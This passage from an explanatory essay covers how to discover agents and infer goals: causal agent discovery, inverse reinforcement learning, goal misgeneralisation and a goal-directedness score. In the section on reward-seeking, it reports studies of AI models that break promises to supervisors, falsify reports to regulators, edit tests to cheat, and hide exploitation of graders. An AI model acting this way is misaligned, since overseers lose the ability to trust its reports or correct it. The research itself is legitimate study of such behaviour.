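In the proof, an agent's decision affects one of its utilities through a chain of other variables. The experimenter makes each variable in the chain copy the one before it, and makes everything else independent of the decision. Choosing 1 then gives a utility of 1, so the agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last link, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 0, and the agent switches. This reveals the arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. If the experimenter cuts off the decision's effects, every rule is equally good and the fixed order keeps the agent from switching,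 so the arrow is terminal. A variable that is only a means cannot produce a terminal arrow, because it cannot change the agent's expected utility once the experimenter cuts off its effects.

Real animals do not always choose the best policy, and nobody can make every variable in an economy behave as they like. The procedure can still find a decision under much weaker conditions, although it may then also label some variables as decisions when they are not. The model has to include the agent's goal or a step towards it, and the agent has to care about that goal or step enough for it to affect the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also needs a change that alters the best policy, and the agent needs a way to respond to that change. A mouse that sometimes chooses badly can meet all of these conditions if it usually switches sides when the cheese is moved.

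### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

A rock that happens to block a pipe does not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' method, because no arrow leads into its mechanism. They contrast their method with a 2018 proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if a goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. That proposal considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent that reduces the flow of water. It also has trouble with very simple choices, because a mouse's rule "go right" is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal would not make it shorter.

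Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock, which could otherwise be described as an agent that values every outcome equally, so that whatever it does is optimal. They accept that this description leads to no false predictions, but point out that it leads to no useful ones either.

A thermostat also fails this test, unless one counts its designers as part of the system. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Everitt replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency comes from evolution, just as a thermostat's comes from its designers. He suggested the term "proper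 agents" for systems that can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again, which include people but probably not ants.

Without such a restriction, almost any product of design or evolution would count as part of an agent. A key would have a different shape if the lock were different, but only because the locksmith would have cut it differently. One solution is to state how quickly the system has to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring this speed with changes that last for different lengths of time. In their example, a person puts on a coat when it gets cold, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. If the experimenter allows an hour for adaptation, the person adapts in time and the species does not.

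*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) considers a robot whose policy was trained entirely inside a learned simulation of its world. If the hardware wears out or conditions change, the policy's actions no longer have the results they had in the simulation. The paper proposes updating the simulation from new experience and retraining the policy inside it, while keeping the reward predictor fixed. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the trained policy alone does not adapt to the new conditions, but the robot and its retraining process together do, and they keep the same goal.

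*RoboAda* (2026) leaves the robot's policy frozen and adds a layer around it that weighs explicit hypotheses about what has changed. The layer is designed to recover the success that such policies lose when physical conditions change in ways they cannot observe. If it works as intended, an experimenter will find adaptation when testing the policy and the layer together, but not when testing the policy alone.

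A frozen network can also respond to new conditions without an added layer if it receives information about them as input. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment. Its training covered individual mechanisms but not combinations of them. Its predictions for new combinations were right 31.6% of the time with no examples and 69.3% of the time with 256 examples in its input. It adapted less well to some other changes. For example, when a new rule made a gate block movement, it often predicted movement through the gate. This network makes predictions and does not pursue a goal of its own, but the result shows that a network's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed.

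### A language model that reads about the change

The same question arises for a language model whose training has ended. Suppose a prompt describes the icy maze, gives the values of *p* and *q*, and asks the model which way to go to get the cheese. A competent model will answer "right" when *q* is 0.9 and "left" when *q* is 0.1.

Whether this counts as adaptation depends on what we count as the model's policy. If the policy is a rule that turns any prompt into an answer, it has not changed, just as Mr Jones's policy does not change when he sees rain and leaves the sprinkler off. But if it is a rule for choosing moves in this maze, which the model learns about from the prompt, then it has changed. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that many systems can be seen either as adapting to their inputs or as following one fixed rule, depending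 on which changes in behaviour an observer decides to count.

When looking for goals, it seems better to treat the prompt as information about the maze. Kenton and colleagues do the same with people, whom an experimenter can tell about a change. Nobody would conclude that a person who hears that the cheese has moved had failed to adapt just because they could be described as following a fixed rule for acting on what they hear. The language model therefore passes a test that most policies trained by trial and error fail.

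If the experimenter edits the prompt but leaves the cheese where it was, the model will still switch. The test therefore shows how the model uses information about a mechanism, but not whether it would detect a change it wasn't told about. The prompt in this example also names the goal, so the model's answer shows only that it can pursue a goal it was given. To find out whether the model has a goal of its own, the experimenter would have to leave the goal out of the prompt and vary only the description of the maze.

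Telling an agent about changes can also reveal what it believes. Suppose the experimenter already knows that the mouse wants cheese, tells it that *q* is 0.9, and lets it find out about the ice for itself. If the mouse goes right, it must be acting as if *p* is above one half. Richens and Everitt's result about causal models generalises this inference. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the agent is told which change is in force and responds with a policy. The agent's regret is the gap between the utility of this policy and that of the best one. For almost all models that meet certain conditions, an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of changes reveals an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is always zero, the model is exact. The experimenter must already know the agent's utility to make this inference, whereas Kenton and colleagues'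 procedure is for finding out what the utility depends on.

### Agents made of parts, and agents with a shared goal

Actor-critic is a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the actual reward.

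Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings 3. The critic learns to predict this, and the actor goes right. The experimenter then changes the world so that going left brings 5. The leave-one-out search holds the critic's predictions fixed while it tests the actor, so the actor keeps choosing right, and the search finds no arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule. If the critic can update its predictions to 5 and 3, the actor switches to left, because it responds to changes in the world only through the critic.

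Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore finds two agents. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Neither has the actual reward as its utility, although the system as a whole clearly pursues it. A modeller can easily misidentify the agents in such a system. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. The usual analysis of that diagram wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward.

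Leaving the critic out of the model gives a better description. Only the action, the state and the reward remain, and the procedure finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested this simpler model without showing why it was legitimate, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that it is. By their criterion, a simple model is a faithful summary of a detailed one if changing the detailed system and then summarising the outcome gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the summary.

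Conversely, they prove that if none of a group's parts has a mechanism that responds to anything, as in a pile of rocks, then describing the group as a single object cannot make it a non-trivial agent. This holds as long as the summary keeps all the information about what the group responds to.

Whether a group counts as an agent can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and used a model that treated each country as one agent to predict the new levels of pollution. They compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original levels. The model's error was 88.6% lower than the baseline's when the median vote decided, and 95.0% lower under a more elaborate voting system. When a random citizen decided for the whole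 country, the model's error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's, so treating the country as an agent didn't help.

The procedure can also merge agents that a modeller would want to keep separate. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it does not know and must infer from their behaviour. Both have the same utility, which is how well things turn out by the person's preferences. Terminal arrows run from this utility to every decision either makes, so the procedure groups the person and the robot as one agent. Kenton and colleagues accept the arrows but think the grouping is wrong, and suggest using what each party knows to tell them apart. The grouping works better as a yes-or-no test of coherence, meaning whether decisions share a goal, than as a way to identify who makes them.

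The procedure can miss an agent altogether. Suppose two agents, Anna and Ben, each make a choice that affects only the other's utility. Anna may still have a reason to choose carefully, because Ben may respond to her policy in a way that affects her. But the theorem assumes that agents do not plan around such responses, and the procedure labels Anna's choice as chance. Both failures occur when a case violates the first assumption, that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and includes at least one decision and one utility.

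### Different variables, different labels

The actor-critic example shows that which variables count as decisions and goals can depend on which variables a modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is its goal. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because people would have built a different thermometer for a different temperature scale. If a modeller leaves out the readings, the goal becomes producing a particular thermometer.

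The same thing happens to the mouse if the model includes its choice and position but not the cheese. The mouse responds to changes in the ice, and its position has no further effects in the model. The procedure therefore labels its position as its goal, which makes the mouse seem to want to be on the right.

Abel and colleagues go much further. They argue that any judgement about agency depends on where one draws the system's boundary, what one counts as the source of its actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these choices arbitrary and conclude that a system is or isn't an agent only relative to a frame of reference made up of such choices.

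The conclusion does depend on the choice of model, but that does not make every model equally good. The two models of the mouse make different predictions. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, a mouse that wants to be on the right should stay there, while a mouse that wants the cheese should go left. Anyone can find out which model is correct by adding the cheese to the model and running the experiment. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame.

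Adding variables corrects the mistake about the mouse, but it can also obscure a system's goal. The reward that the whole actor-critic system pursues appears in the simpler model but not in the detailed one. Which model to use depends on whether one wants to predict the parts or the whole. In his comments on the post, Kenton said he had no results on this, but he expected that a model with an agent would still have one after such simplifications, though the number of agents and the labels of particular variables might change.

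Kenton and colleagues also advise that variables should describe things that matter to the modeller, and that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. They add that the value of one variable should never rule out a value of another by logic alone. Separate utility nodes for bicycle lovers and bicycle haters would break this last requirement.

### The same mouse without mechanisms

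*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which shares two authors, MacDermott and Everitt, with *Discovering Agents*, raises a more serious objection. In its version of the example, the cheese appears on a random side, and the mouse sees where it is and then moves towards it or away from it. A modeller can draw the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as part of the mechanism that determines whether going right leads to cheese, and the definition does not determine which variables are mechanisms. The two models describe essentially the same situation, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables.

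Carey had made much the same point in his comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues. Everitt replied by citing an appendix to the paper, which derives the division from repetition. Its example is a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. What happens in the first round affects the rule the program uses in the second. If a modeller merges the rounds into one, the program's rule and the way options produce rewards become mechanisms, and the effect of past rewards on the rule becomes an arrow between them. The modeller only needs to know which events happen in each round.

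This reply gives a reasonable answer for the mouse. The position of cheese that moves every round, in full view of the mouse, is an ordinary variable, while a rule for placing the cheese that stays the same for a hundred rounds is a mechanism. The two drawings therefore correspond to different experiments, and seeing the mouse run towards visible cheese is not enough to show that it adapts. To test whether it does, the experimenter could make the ice so slippery, for many rounds, that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that wants the cheese should learn to set off away from it, whereas one that approaches whatever cheese it sees will keep heading towards it and missing. A model without mechanism variables does not represent this experiment, so when the procedure finds no agent in such a model, we should conclude that nobody has yet tested for one.

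The reply works less well for agents that can change their policy in the middle of a round. In a comment on the same post by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that people and other reflective agents can do this after a single event, and that other agents may take this into account. A person who slips once might guess that the ice has changed and choose differently at the next step. A modeller can treat each step as a separate round, but then has to decide how short a round should be. A language model can read about a change and act on it within one conversation, so there may be no natural length for its rounds.

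Leventov also doubted that the procedure gives a usable way to discover agents from data. Everitt replied that its main value is conceptual. Nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, but knowing which experiment would settle an argument about agents makes the argument more precise. This aim is more modest than some of the paper's language suggests, but the procedure can still resolve cases such as the actor-critic system, where a modeller can work out the result of each intervention from the design. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids labelling mechanisms by scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour in an ordinary causal model, but the score may not hold under changed conditions.

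## Which goals can be inferred from behaviour

A causal model can show that a mouse cares about cheese. To predict what the mouse will do in a new maze, we also need to know what it wants and how strongly. Researchers usually express this as a reward function, which describes a goal by scoring states or actions. They look for a reward function that the agent's behaviour maximises, but one exists for any behaviour, so finding one doesn't by itself show what the agent wants.

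### A goal for every behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), describes a robot that does nothing but twitch. Its behaviour maximises this utility function:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot's policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A robot that always twitches maximises a utility function that gives it a point for each twitch, since no other behaviour would earn more. A similar function can be written for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", or for one that follows a list of random moves. Shah used the robot to answer the argument that a highly intelligent AI will look as if it maximises expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals. The robot also maximises a utility function, so doing so is not enough to make an agent goal-directed.

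This utility function cannot predict behaviour because it only restates the policy. An observer who has watched the robot for an hour can write down the function for that hour, but has to see the next twitch before adding it to the function. A goal helps to predict behaviour only if we restrict what can count as a goal. We might require the reward to depend only on the present state of the world, to have a short description, or to stay the same when circumstances change. Such restrictions can also exclude real goals. A reward that depends only on the present state cannot describe a person's goal of keeping a promise, because whether they have kept it depends on what they said earlier.

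Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can fit a utility function to it, since coherence also depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. In one of her examples, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the time together. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Grace expects the second couple to resolve their conflict eventually and drive off. A behavioural account can also distinguish the couples if it considers what they would do in other circumstances. If the mountain road closed, the second couple would probably go to the sea, and the first would stay where they were.

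### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggest using it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

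The observer knows the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The observer also knows the agent's discount factor *γ*, which is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. Only the reward function is unknown.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* why it can matter which reward function is the true one. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who criticised economic forecasting in 1976 because people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a pattern fitted to their past behaviour may fail to predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a reward function that reproduces what an agent does now may wrongly predict what it would do elsewhere.

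Even perfect knowledge of an optimal policy leaves many reward functions possible. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. Doubling all the rewards changes nothing either. A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe. Choose any function *Φ* that assigns a number to each state, and add a bonus or penalty to each step from state *s* to state *s*′:

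new reward = old reward + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

Suppose a mouse passes through a hall on its way to the kitchen. Let *Φ* be 1 in the hall and 0 everywhere else, and let *γ* be 0.9. The mouse gains 0.9 for entering the hall and loses 1 for leaving it one step later. After discounting, that loss counts as 0.9, so the two cancel. If the mouse lingers, it loses 0.1 for each extra step, and the discounted total is still zero once it has left. An observer therefore can't tell whether the mouse enjoys entering the hall and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about the hall. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards can alter the best policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

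When several reward functions fit an agent's behaviour, Ng and Russell's method chooses the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The result depends on the researchers' rule for choosing as well as on the agent's behaviour.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward function will be used. Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), treat goals as partially identifiable, meaning the data narrow the reward function down to a set. They identify every transformation of the rewards that preserves the optimal policies in a given task. Any reward function in the set is enough to build a robot that copies the mouse in the same house, because the observed policy is optimal under all of them. Predicting what the mouse would do in a different house may require narrowing the set further. For similar reasons,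 measures of the distance between two reward functions usually ignore shaping and scale.

### A mouse with two squares

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action it prefers, but not how strongly. Cao and colleagues therefore consider an agent that sometimes takes worse actions, but takes them less often the worse they are. In their model, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus depends on a number *λ*, and a larger *λ* makes the choices more random. How often the agent takes each action then gives information about how strongly it prefers one action to another.

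This still does not settle the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that the observed policy is optimal for

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ*E[*v*(*s*′)]

whatever function *v* one chooses. Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and E[*v*(*s*′)] is the average of *v* over the states that the action may lead to. The function *v* gives the value of being in a state, including everything the agent can expect to gain from there on. The policy does not reveal it. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves *n* unknowns, which are the values of *v*.

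For example, suppose a mouse lives in two squares. From either square, turning left always takes it to the left square and turning right always takes it to the right square. Let *λ* be 1 and *γ* be 0.9. An observer finds that the mouse turns right 80% of the time from either square.

If *v* is the same in both squares, the formula gives a reward that is 1.39 higher for turning right than for turning left, whichever square the mouse is in. If *v* is 1.54 higher in the right square, the reward does not depend on the turn, but it is 1.54 higher for each step that the mouse begins in the right square. The mouse may therefore like turning right or like being on the right. Both goals, and many mixtures of them, predict exactly the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume that the agent does not look ahead, which is equivalent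 to assuming that *v* is constant. Applied to this mouse, such a method would give the result that it likes turning right, even if it actually likes being on the right.

Now suppose the experimenter swaps the passages, so that turning right leads to the left square, and gives the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that likes turning right will still turn right 80% of the time, while one that likes the right square will turn left 80% of the time.

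Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two environments is enough to fix its reward function, up to the addition of a constant, if the environments differ in the right way. Each environment gives its own version of the formula, with its own unknown *v*. Since the reward is the same in both, the two versions must agree for every state and action. This produces *nk* equations for 2*n* unknowns. The environments differ enough if the equation

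*w*(*s*) − *γ*E[*w*(*s*′)] = *w̃*(*s*) − *γ̃*Ẽ[*w̃*(*s*′)]

can hold for every state and action only when *w* or *w̃* is constant, where the tildes mark the second environment. Swapping the mouse's passages meets this condition. It is also possible that no single reward function fits both policies, in which case the observer learns that the agent is not pursuing the same goal in the way the model assumes.

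The experimenter could also change the discount factor instead of the passages, for example by making each trial more likely to end after every step. If *γ* fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the mouse that likes turning right would still do so 80% of the time, but the one that likes the right square would turn right only 68% of the time, because it would have less time there.

Small changes are much less informative. If the mouse ends up in the wrong square 1% of the time, the one that likes the right square will turn right 79.5% of the time instead of 80%, and the observer would need tens of thousands of choices to notice the difference. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policy can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

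The theorem gives a mathematical reason to study goals by changing the environment, since more observation of the original one would never distinguish the two mice. But it assumes that the agent knows how the new environment works and chooses as well there as in the old one, and that the observer knows *λ*. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action. If they can also depend on the next state, potential shaping remains possible however the experimenter rearranges the passages.

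### Goals and mistakes

All of these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent whose rationality is unknown. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors.

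Consider a mouse that always goes where the cheese is most likely to be, and changes direction whenever the experimenter makes the ice slippery enough or moves the cheese. Several combinations of reward and planner produce this behaviour:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | Takes the action most likely to achieve its goal |
| To avoid cheese | Takes the action least likely to achieve its goal |
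| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that happens to lead to cheese |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

No change to the ice or the cheese can distinguish between these, because they predict the same moves in every case. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. The mouse that wants to make exactly the moves it makes has the same kind of goal as Shah's twitching robot.

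Scientists usually respond to such a choice by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this preference does not help. Turning a mouse that is good at getting cheese into one that is bad at avoiding it takes two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in the planner, so the two programs have almost the same length. The mouse that wants nothing also has a short description. Anyone with a program for a sensible planner and reward can run it to obtain the policy, then add a few lines that treat the policy as a fixed rule. The resulting program is never much longer than the shortest one that fits the mouse's behaviour.

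A realistic account of a person would probably be longer than that. An irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates people's wants from their errors has to state the size of each error. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone does not supply this information, because people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind. They offer this part as a conjecture. Their argument about minus signs, which does not depend on it, shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

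A mouse that wants to avoid cheese but is bad at it acts just like a mouse that seeks cheese. This poses little problem for a behavioural account, which says the two mice have the same goal and needs only a convention that agents tend to bring about what they want. Only a mentalistic account needs other evidence to tell them apart.

The convention is less helpful with people, who pursue their goals imperfectly. Someone may say she wants to save money but spend it every payday. She may prefer spending, or she may want to save and give in to temptation. In work from 2015 that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that people might have particular biases, such as placing too much weight on immediate rewards, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. If temptation explains her spending, she might agree today to lock away next month's savings, even though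 she would spend the money if she had access to it on payday. Someone who prefers spending would have no reason to agree. This inference depends on guessing the right kind of bias. It can go badly wrong if errors are assumed to be only random, because a mistake that someone repeats every month then looks like a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer has to add "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions. They suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest.

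Other kinds of evidence can narrow down the possible goals. An observer can ask people what they prefer, and the developers of an AI system know how they trained it. A system rewarded for collecting coins is unlikely to be trying to avoid them and always failing. But even complete knowledge of the rewards used in training is not enough to determine what goal a system learnt.

### Moving the coin

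*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received 10 points for reaching it and nothing for anything else. An agent whose goal was to reach the coin would have made the same moves as one whose goal was to go right, so the agent's high score in training could not show which goal it had learnt.

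The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which is when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

Counting how often the agent got the coin would have been misleading, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any interest in coins. Langosco and colleagues used a similar check, measuring how often an agent would hit a coin that it could not see. As in the test for the controlled variable, one has to predict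 what would happen if the agent did not care about the coin.

The agent could also have been heading for the wall, since the coin had always been next to one. To test this, the researchers made it possible to walk through the wall. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going every time. The system had an actor-critic design, and the critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall. The presence of a coin made no clear difference to these ratings. The same training had left the actor and the critic tracking different things, and neither was tracking the coin.

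An agent that fails to get the coin might also have no goal at all. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two kinds of model explained an agent's movements, one in which the agent pursues a goal and one in which it is a mechanical device. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went to where its target used to be. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

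Two further experiments tested other pairs of goals. In one, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training didn't distinguish between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape, so its preference for colour came from the learning process. In the other, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. This suggests that it valued keys for more than opening chests.

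Langosco and colleagues compare their results with the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. If the coin is always on the right, an observer cannot tell which goal explains the agent's moves, and the training process has no basis for reinforcing one goal over the other. More varied environments help in both cases. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent learnt to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

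### Pleasing the user or getting reward

MacDermott and colleagues describe a sycophantic language model whose goal may be to please its user or to get more reward. The coin example has the same problem. If the people or programs that scored the model's answers in training favoured agreement, both goals would have led to the same answers.

Bringing these two goals into conflict is harder than moving a coin. Once training is over, the model no longer receives any reward, so its behaviour can depend only on what it believes would earn reward. The experimenter could state this in the prompt, but the model might not believe it, or might guess that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that followed such a statement and another that suspected a test. The first answered "4" when a user asked for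 an odd number and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The second recognised a conflict between user and grader as a test, and sided with the user for that reason. Its answer showed what it thought the testers wanted, but not whose wishes it would follow otherwise.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles, academic papers and internal memos, that treated an invented fact as true. For example, some documents said that the program grading a model's code rewards one way of writing lists, while users prefer another. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer, and never showed a model acting on either, so the trained model could not simply copy the behaviour.

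Teaching the model about the grader alone was not enough. If it learnt that the grader favoured one style and switched to it, it might have concluded that users liked that style too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learnt that the grader wants a style *f* and users want its opposite, and the other learnt the reverse. They then measured

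gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f*) − (rate of *f* when users want *f*)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The same method was used to compare the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law, and to compare those two with each other.

They applied this to four versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, taken from different stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever authority they compared it with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If the later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The grader's gap clearly increased in two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed in the other two.

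Another experiment tested something more serious than coding style. Some copies of the model learnt that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others learnt the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
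|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For coding style, Højmark and colleagues mainly compare odds, because a gap in percentage points can understate an effect when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. The belief that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the models could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

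The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. An observer who had seen only the copies that broke their promises 9% of the time might have concluded that the model valued honesty. The same design could be used on the sycophantic model. One copy would learn that graders penalise flattery although users enjoy it, and the other would learn that graders reward flattery although users dislike it. If the first copy flattered less than the second, this would be evidence that the model was pursuing reward.

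To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose goals they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That is plausible, but the check only partly supports the method. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where it learnt to cheat by editing the tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised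 the gap from 2 points to 15.

Other researchers have also built models with known goals to test methods of this kind. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of the systems used to score its answers and hides this. It replicates a model whose hidden objective four teams had tried to uncover in an exercise earlier that year.

The results for o3 come from a single training run and from versions without the safety training a released model would have. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so the absence of a gap in a new model might mean only that the model had not absorbed the documents. Further training might change more than a model's beliefs, but this would not easily explain why the gap grew between the early and late versions.

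Even a large gap leaves several goals possible. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to change what approval leads to, much as the tests for terminal arrows do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Each would need its own experiment, in which the model believed that getting reward and getting the other thing it might want required different actions.

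## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward function that best fits an agent's behaviour, but the best fit may still be poor. Even a mouse that wanders at random has some best-fitting goal. To distinguish it from a mouse seeking cheese, we need to know how much the goal helps us predict what the mouse does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* introduced a score for this, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing.

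### A score for the mouse

Take the paper's mouse, which sees the cheese before it moves left or right. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes to it 80% of the time. We can calculate its score in four steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each level of success that the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. A mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right. But the most random way is to succeed 80% of the time on both sides, which assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its success rate.
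3. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's moves, using the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each move. The best one here is the 80% policy, which scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which gives each direction a probability of one half and so scores log 0.5 = −0.69.

The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. In general,

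MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d*|*o*) − log(1/*k*) ) ]

Here *m* is one of the most random policies from the second step, *d* is the action the agent takes, *o* is what it observes before acting, and *k* is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows its actual policy.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG for cheese |
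|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
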